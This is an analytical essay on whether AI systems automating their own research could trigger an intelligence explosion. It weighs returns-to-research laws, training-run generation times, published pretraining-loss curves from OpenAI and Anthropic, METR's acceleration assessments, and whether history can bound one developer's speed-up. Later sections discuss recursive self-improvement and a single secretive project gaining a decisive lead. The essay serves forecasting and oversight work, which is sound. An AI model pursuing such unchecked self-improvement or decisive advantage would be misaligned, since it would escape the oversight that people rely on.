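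Trammell's argument changes what we can infer from the historical estimates. If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware still doesn't explode in his model. If r is above 1, an explosion no longer follows, because the ceiling might rise too slowly. He believes parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important constraint. If so, we can learn very little from the historical data about where the ceiling is.

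He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what point extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination software moves that point. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, although larger groups will also use up the easy improvements sooner. In the paper behind his article, he also suggests checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of one another, so that people could have discovered them all at once, or had to come in sequence because each depends on the last. Small models train quickly, so neither test would show how much the length of the largest training runs slows research.

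### The time between research rounds

AI developers have to wait for training runs, much as Covid-19 vaccine makers had to wait for final trials. The runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how such waits affect a feedback loop. He uses "generation time" to mean the length of one round of improvement.

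The law of motion treats feedback as continuous, so each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. This is why a constant r above 1 leads to an infinite technology level within a finite time. But if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the technology level remains finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

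Progress could reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds kept getting shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could shorten rounds indefinitely.

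The delay can matter long before progress approaches infinity. In Chan and colleagues' timetable, software efficiency rises about 320-fold in 17 months. If the exponents and initial pace are the same but the AI researchers improve only every three months, when a new model is ready, efficiency rises only about 15-fold over the same period. That is barely more than the 14-fold rise from a steady doubling every 4.5 months. If new models arrive monthly, efficiency rises about 40-fold. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but most of the gain in the original timetable comes from improvements taking effect immediately.

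Developers don't always have to wait for a new model. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can repeatedly improve an existing model through further training, and that more efficient training would reduce the time needed to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows how much time either method can save. But a developer that uses its efficiency gains to train a more capable model in the same three months does not shorten the round.

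Feedback loops also differ greatly in their generation times. An AI system can rewrite the software through which it uses tools in seconds, whereas improving pretraining takes months and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

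He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could pass through several phases. Progress would speed up as automation shortened the rounds, then settle into much faster exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the technology approached its limits. He stresses that these limits would not make the explosion safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

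It would also be hard to tell during the first phase how the process would end. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the technology level would still be finite at every date, although the early figures might look like the start of a run to infinity. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that period. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

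## The measured pace of AI developers as they automate research

Most estimates of how far AI could speed up its own development rely on data from other technologies, or from years when people did nearly all AI research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures for a period in which AI systems do much of the work. By these figures, research effort has risen far faster than progress.

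### More code and more experiments

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers work throughout the day with coding agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

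Use of these agents has grown quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, Fortune (2026) reported, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* calculates that growth rate by valuing the same usage at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

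None of this measures research effort, because an agent can use a lot of tokens retrying something that doesn't work. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* comes closer, reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Total effort is 4.1 times what the staff would manage alone if an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, but only 1.3 times if it's worth a tenth as much.

Lines of code are a worse guide. Suppose new software lets the bicycle maker's engineers draw eight times as many battery layouts, but the workshop can't build and test any more batteries than before. The bike's range will improve only slightly faster, if at all. AI systems may also write more code than a person would for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

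OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside an index of model capabilities. Only the index could stand for the technology level in the law of motion; experiments are part of the effort that raises that level. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that researchers also had more computing power by then, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

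*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Self-reports like this can easily be too high, because people tend to compare the time they spent with how long the same tasks would have taken by hand, even though they would have skipped many of those tasks without AI.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

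On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is closer to a direct measure of progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, and in this case the text came from OpenAI's own codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling this codebase "a very good held out" test, because it isn't public, so models can't have memorised it.

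The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a loss of 0.904, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40% (assuming natural logarithms, as is usual). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same fixed sample. It fits two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

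Cotra, Denain and Cunningham find this striking because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A scaling law describes how loss depends on effective compute, C, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The usual form is

L = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

where L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and a and α are constants. If C grows at a steady rate g, then

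yearly fall in loss = α · g · (L − L₀)

As the loss L approaches its floor L₀, steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss by less each year. So for the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the growth rate g must have risen at least 7.1-fold.

If effective compute had been tripling every year until 2026, a sevenfold acceleration would mean it was now growing about 2,400-fold a year. If it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, it would now need to grow only about 6-fold a year. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore much easier to believe if OpenAI's pretraining had previously been going badly.

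### Why the loss fell faster

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. Over most of that period, OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason at length before answering.

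The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this stall and its end explain most of the break. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept having ideas. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and expanded its training runs to use computing power it hadn't been able to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative has to improve on it.

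On METR's two lines, the loss fell by about 0.044 in the two years before the break and 0.117 in the nine months after it. If researchers had the ideas at a steady pace throughout, the true rate was about 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate instead of seven times. The stall also lowered the old rate, so the real acceleration could be smaller still.

The timing also makes it less likely that AI-assisted research caused the original break. Outside estimates cited by gw suggest that large training runs take three or four months, so much of the research behind a model released in February or March 2026 was finished before the end of 2025, when OpenAI's use of agents was a small fraction of what it became by June. AI assistance could still explain why the loss kept falling so fast. The unreleased internal model has a loss of 0.732, 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a drop that would have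 taken more than a year at the old rate. If OpenAI was drawing on a store of old ideas, either the store had not yet run out or another source of progress had replaced it.

More computing power is the hardest explanation to assess, because OpenAI would have needed it both to end the stall and to keep scaling up afterwards. A measurement error is also possible. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict. That would hide some of the progress between the two models and make the early trend look too flat, but this change couldn't have produced a break in 2026.

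### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's equivalent record on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the values on Kaplan's charts. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 in November, a rate of 0.043 a year since April.

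Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster, but only about twice as fast, and even that figure is probably slightly too high because Mythos Preview existed inside the company before its release. The two companies used different test data, so their loss values can't be compared. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's reading that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which may partly explain why OpenAI's break looks so much sharper. This is what one would expect if gw is right about the stall.

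Computing power looks like a weaker explanation at Anthropic. Co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic's researchers still needed large amounts of computing power to run experiments and generate training data.

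### Why broader measures show no break

Pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan's main example is reinforcement learning. The table lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
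| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. It rose by 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, so it climbed more slowly in the period when the loss fell most.

Techkoll summarises an explanation for this mismatch from a 5 December research note by the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. The researchers suggest that a model's score depends partly on how well it predicts the next token and partly on how well it reasons over a long series of tokens. Models can write as much as they need in the tests behind both indices, so both abilities raise their scores. OpenAI's models improved mainly at reasoning in 2024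 and 2025, and the balance later shifted towards next-token prediction. Their overall scores could therefore rise steadily even though each ability improved in bursts.

METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and the explanation is only a hypothesis, but it fits the table. A developer may have moved its effort from one part of training to another, and anyone who estimates the speed of advance from only one part will then see an acceleration that didn't occur in training as a whole.

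### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of a general acceleration at one developer. A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

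The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is taken literally, AI alone would have raised the speed of advance about 1.8-fold.

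Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in its own public statement in August, where it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

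If the pace of progress has doubled, research labour must have increased by much more. Cotra reasons that capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research effort is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. Labour must then have risen by the square of that speedup, a factor of four to nine. Sustaining the faster pace for several months also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report.

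This calculation assumes a duplication exponent λ of 1. With the chess program's 0.39, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would take 35 to 280 times as much labour. But Cotra pictures each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than extra colleagues who partly repeat one another's work. A λ near 1 is reasonable for that kind of help, and if she's right, past increases in the number of researchers are a poor guide to its effect.

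Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that better models quickly add to research labour, and as weaker evidence about the later steps in the feedback loop. A doubling counts against the view that labour hardly matters without more compute, but it is consistent with compute limiting progress to several times today's pace.

### One speed-up for each developer?

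The doubling might have nothing to do with AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Agents were then too weak to be the cause, and the usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, which may be the result of the same advance a year later.

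Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. Across the industry, progress sped up on three of four capability measures, and was best described by two separate trends, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so can easily use reinforcement learning.

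METR's account leaves room for some of this, since METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. Hiring could be part of the reason. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, counts two who mentioned hiring. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. dprkay also redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump when the large Mythos models arrived. With that jump, the data fit a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the change begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview.

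If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's progress should settle onto a new straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance caused it, the line should keep getting steeper as models improve. The AECI scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November. That is faster than the 29 points a year that dprkay reads off METR's chart, but three models over three months are far too few to establish a new trend.

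### Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Yet in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The two statements don't have to conflict, though Google might have changed its mind or its progress might have changed between them. AI could be supplying the extra effort needed to keep a constant pace as research gets harder, just as chipmakers kept adding engineers to sustain Moore's law. A constant pace shows that AI has not yet added more than the growing difficulty of research takes away.

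### Has discovery sped up in public?

Developers choose which of their own figures to publish, so it helps to look at results that anyone can count. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects public records of discoveries and looks for changes in their pace since January. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit.

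| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The increase was smaller for more serious vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities with known attacks rose by 10% from the previous six months, compared with 45% for all vulnerabilities, although attacks can take months or years to appear. A count of vulnerabilities is an absolute total, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage gains used for most other technologies.

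METR found some acceleration in mathematics but struggled to measure it. New combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 a month in January to 743 in July, but papers vary enormously in value. AI helped solve three problems from established lists. METR also quotes Anthropic's account of its result on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that goes into choosing problems, training models and checking solutions.

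METR also examined seven series that track how well people can optimise something, and found no clear acceleration in any of them:

- **Stockfish** has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Only one change to the program credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
- **NanoGPT**, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, has five contributions credited to AI. They account for a fairly small share of progress. Records have come regularly since September 2025, but after eight months with very few.
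- **CIFAR-10**, a similar contest in image recognition, has a record set by AI that cut the previous time by about 23%, which is not unusual by past standards.
- **Gurobi**, a commercial program for planning problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its last four yearly releases.
- **MIPLIB**, a public library of such planning problems, had its largest waves of improved solutions in 2019 and 2020.
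- **The Hutter Prize** for compressing text has had no new record since October 2023.
- **Matrix multiplication** has a theoretical limit on its cost that mathematicians have barely lowered since 2010, and people wrote every proof.

METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best previous results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power.

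One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing them. If effort rose tenfold there and hardly at all in chess programming, we couldn't infer anything about the returns to research in either field from the difference in pace. This explanation fits NanoGPT less well, because people had already used many tokens on the contest with little to show for it, according to Jerry Tworek, whom METR quotes.

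AI may also be better suited to some kinds of discovery than others, either because developers have trained it more on them or because of the problems themselves. Some fields may also keep poor records, which would make any acceleration harder to see.

Secrecy is the explanation that matters most for AI developers, who have good reason to hide algorithms that make their models cheaper to train. Some have published isolated examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, made one important calculation in the company's Gemini models 23% faster but shortened their training by only 1%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Without a full record of such gains and the effort behind them, outsiders can't tell whether the gains are coming faster than before.

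## Whether history can bound one developer's acceleration

AI developers keep much of the evidence about their own pace secret, so outsiders would like a limit on it that doesn't depend on internal figures. History might supply one. If decades of research on chips, crops and software show how much speed extra effort buys, then a developer that multiplies its effort should speed up by that much and no more. The argument needs five premises:

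1. A stable law links research effort to the speed of advance.
2. We know the law's exponents for AI.
3. The law still holds when effort grows far faster than it ever has.
4. The law holds for one developer as it does for a whole field.
5. Nothing outside the law adds speed.

If all five are true, a developer that multiplies its effort by m at first advances m^λ times as fast, and the gain then shrinks as the remaining problems get harder. If one is false, a weaker conclusion may still hold.

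People also use "bound" to mean different things. Estimated exponents give a range of plausible speeds, but the true speed can fall outside it. The fastest past accelerations give a base rate, which we can use to judge how unusual a given speed-up would be, but not to rule it out. Steps that take a fixed time set a strict limit, since five successive three-month training runs can't fit into one year.

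### Does one law hold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, doubts that any single law describes how performance responds to investment. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reviews about a dozen records, from chess programs to the evolution of the human brain. Some show exponential gains and others linear ones. He warns that people deciding which record is most like AI will tend to pick the one that gives the answer they already prefer.

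The returns to research, r, are more than twenty times higher for chips than for corn, which supports his view. But he also notes that most of the records are fairly regular over time. AI's own history could therefore still provide a bound, as long as the exponents stay constant within it.

The exponents might not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues let them change as the technology improves, and expect AI to cause "growth spurts" because it will help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 30 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.03, so efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on the cheaper step would save almost nothing. Other steps have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast.

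Anyone who estimated β during such a spurt would expect the fast progress to last too long. A new method can cause the opposite error, as ceramic superconductors did. Without constant exponents, AI's record supports a forecast only while researchers keep working on similar problems with similar methods, and nobody can tell in advance when that will end.

### What thirty times the effort would buy

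Suppose the law holds and a developer multiplies its research effort by 30 overnight. The immediate speed-up is 30^λ, which is 2.8 if λ is 0.3, 7.7 if it is 0.6, and 30 if it is 1. Estimates of λ cover this whole range, so λ alone makes the immediate speed-up uncertain by a factor of about ten.

If effort then stays at its new level, progress slows as the technology improves. Each doubling of the technology level cuts the speed by 13% if β is 0.2, by half if β is 1, and by seven eighths if β is 3. Faster research also reaches the harder problems sooner. If g is the original speed and t is the time in years since the jump, then

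speed compared with before = 30^λ / (1 + β · g · 30^λ · t)

The table uses a λ of 0.6 and assumes that efficiency was tripling every year before the jump, which makes g about 1.1.

| β | Speed at once | After 3 months | After a year | Old pace returns after | Efficiency gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.7 times | 5.4 times | 2.9 times | 4 years | 141-fold |
| 1 | 7.7 times | 2.5 times | 0.8 times | 9.5 months | 9.5-fold |
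| 3 | 7.7 times | 1.05 times | 0.3 times | 3 months | 3-fold |

The top row uses a value of β close to that for chips, and the bottom row uses one close to that for the American economy. In the bottom row, the developer ends the year with the same threefold gain it would have made at its old pace.

History can narrow this range, because some combinations of λ and β conflict with AI's record. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 3, tripling efficiency every year would have required effort to grow about 240-fold a year, but staff at leading developers grew only about 2.4-fold. If r is instead 1.2, close to the estimates for computer vision, a λ of 0.3, 0.6 or 1 goes with a β of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.83, and efficiency rises 10-fold, 27-fold or 56-fold in the first year. These gains equal between two and four years of progress at the old pace.

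This is the most useful bound the historical method offers, but it requires an accurate value of r. Estimates for AI range from well below 1, when computing power is fixed, to almost 2. By the time the old pace returns, efficiency has risen 30^r-fold, which is about 4-fold if r is 0.4 and 640-fold if r is 1.9.

The example also leaves out feedback, because it holds effort at 30 times its old level even though the AI systems doing the research keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated the strength of this feedback. In their model, progress accelerates without outside help if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency.

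They take the returns to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Its engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. A doubling of efficiency would then raise effort by only about 50%, so the acceleration would not sustain itself.

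The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that each extra point now adds more than it used to, which an average since early 2025 hides. Anthropic staff have since informally reported a 12-fold gain. That would be 17% per point if spread over 16 points, or 10% if spread over 25, and the newer models do score higher than Opus 4.8. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be 8% per point, and the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself.

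### Effort growing faster than ever before

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. Even at 5%, a 30-fold increase would take about 70 years. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all of a developer's research, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the developer's AI workforce 100-fold within months or years.

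Nobody has observed how technology responds to such abrupt growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the steady growth behind estimates of r to last if AI feedback becomes strong. Effort has already started to change abruptly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

The law could overestimate or underestimate the speed-up. If AI researchers duplicate one another's work more than people do, or have to wait for experiments, the speed-up will be smaller than 30^λ. It will be larger if they are better researchers than the people they replace, because the law includes only the number of researchers, not their ability.

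Yudkowsky bases his case on this second possibility, borrowing an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed a regular trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that a regularity observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy.

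Yudkowsky sees the same weakness in historical growth curves. Human brains have hardly changed during recorded history. People have reinvested their discoveries in better tools and education, but never in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own mind. He concludes that past human progress can't bound what such a system will achieve.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the engineers start to run on those computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that takes 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He thinks the example shows that the old trend would be a minimum for what faster engineers could do, though he doesn't take the 36-month figure seriously.

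The economist Robin Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning. In a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson argues that people who forecast from the details of a case quickly accumulate errors, and that they do better by looking at how similar cases turned out. He counts perhaps four earlier transitions to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimates from their timing and size that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month.

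The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so Hanson's base rate implies growth 180 to 780 times as fast. This base rate gives no reason to rule out a dramatic acceleration. It also rests on four events in 600 million years, all on a far larger scale than a single company.

Other comparisons give different answers. Yudkowsky mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated Moore's law, and an online commenter who grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have come true 0% of the time. Records of single technologies are more relevant. Among those AI Impacts examined, the highest superconducting temperature began to rise 14 times as fast after one discovery, and the airspeed record began to rise 8 times as fast. A tenfold change of pace in one measure is therefore rare, but it has happened.

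The historical record still has some use despite Yudkowsky's strong argument, because much of what β measures is a property of the problem. If a chip design becomes harder to improve because engineers have already found the simple changes, an AI engineer will also have fewer simple changes left to find. But we can't learn from the record how much effort a better mind is worth. Yudkowsky thinks that better thinking counts for more than faster thinking or larger brains, and that either of those counts for more than extra researchers, since no number of chimpanzees could replace one human scientist.

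If a developer runs 30 times as many researchers as before, and each is worth ten of the old ones, effort rises 300-fold. With a λ of 0.6, the immediate speed-up is then 31-fold, instead of the 7.7-fold that the increase in numbers alone would give. The historical exponents can still bound the effect of adding researchers of known ability, at least when the increase is modest. Yudkowsky concedes that his approach gives only vague, qualitative predictions, so it can't supply a better numerical bound.

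### From a whole field to one firm

The records for chips, crops and national economies combine the work of many organisations. A single developer supplies only part of the research behind its progress, so multiplying its own effort by 30 multiplies the total by only 1 + 29s, where s is the developer's original share.

| Developer's share of the relevant research | Rise in total effort | Immediate speed-up with λ = 0.6 |
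|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 20% | 6.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 50% | 15.5-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 100% | 30-fold | 7.7-fold |

This calculation treats inside and outside research as interchangeable and assumes that outsiders continue working as before. If every developer automates at once, total effort rises nearly 30-fold and the discount mostly disappears.

Research on R&D spillovers suggests that outside ideas matter a great deal. A 2013 study of American companies between 1981 and 2001, by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, found that the return on R&D to society as a whole was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. Much of the benefit of one firm's research therefore goes to others. The study measured returns in money across many industries, so we can't infer the value of s for an AI developer from it.

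Borrowing also lets a developer that has fallen behind move faster than any law for the whole field would allow. Yudkowsky compares China's economy, then growing by about 8% a year, with Australia's, growing by 3%. China was growing faster because it could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Similarly, an AI developer could make several years of progress in one by adopting its competitors' methods. A bound based on the field's exponents can apply only to a developer at the frontier. Even there, it fails if the developer has a store of unused ideas, as OpenAI may have had before its pretraining recovered in 2026.

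Ideas can also return to the developer that first had them after others have built on them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease. The number measures how much an improvement in AI helps later research, relative to how much harder that research has become. If it is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one round of development to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

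Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither can sustain an acceleration alone. If each also passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4, the pair's reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and their improvements compound. A bound calculated for an isolated developer can therefore be too low for the same developer in a field where developers share results.

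In Burtsev's simulation, three laboratories that share freely go from broadly human-level AI to far more capable AI in 2.8 years, though none would be self-sustaining alone. Three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort and one starts exactly at the self-sustaining threshold. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so the simulation shows only that sharing could matter this much.

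Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog debate in late 2008 was largely about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson holds that innovation comes in many small pieces spread over many firms, so a single project rarely gets far ahead. Yudkowsky summarises this as the view that no one AI could contribute more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, though Hanson had not confirmed this wording. On this view, a developer's speed can't differ much from the field's, because most of the developer's improvements come from the field.

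Yudkowsky agrees that no nation has left the others far behind, because knowledge crosses borders. But early humans left chimpanzees behind, because the genetic changes that improved human brains never reached the chimpanzees. An AI project could pull ahead in the same way if it kept its methods secret, had few rivals, and used a design too different for them to copy its improvements. He argues that a seven-day lead could become decisive if research feedback was also very strong.

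Today's AI industry has features of both pictures. A few developers lead and hide their best algorithms, but they arrive at similar methods. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic gained from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. If efficiency triples every year, a one-year delay puts the follower behind by a factor of three. If the leader moved ten times as fast and the delay stayed at a year, the gap would be a factor of nearly 60,000. Followers with similar AI systems might copy ten times as fast too, which would keep the gap small.

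Hanson's pattern is good evidence about industries in which ideas spread faster than any one firm can improve, but much weaker evidence about a leader that has come to improve faster than ideas spread. If we can't infer a single firm's progress from its field's, the historical exponents may still bound the field as a whole, but they don't determine how unevenly progress is divided among firms.

### Speed from outside the law

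Even a correct bound on the speed-up in research wouldn't bound the developer's overall pace, because AI also improves when developers use more computing power for training. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.5 and 1.1, which add up to 2.6. If research on algorithms becomes 7.7 times as fast and compute keeps growing at the same rate, the total rises to 10, so overall progress is 3.8 times as fast. Faster or slower growth in compute would change that figure.

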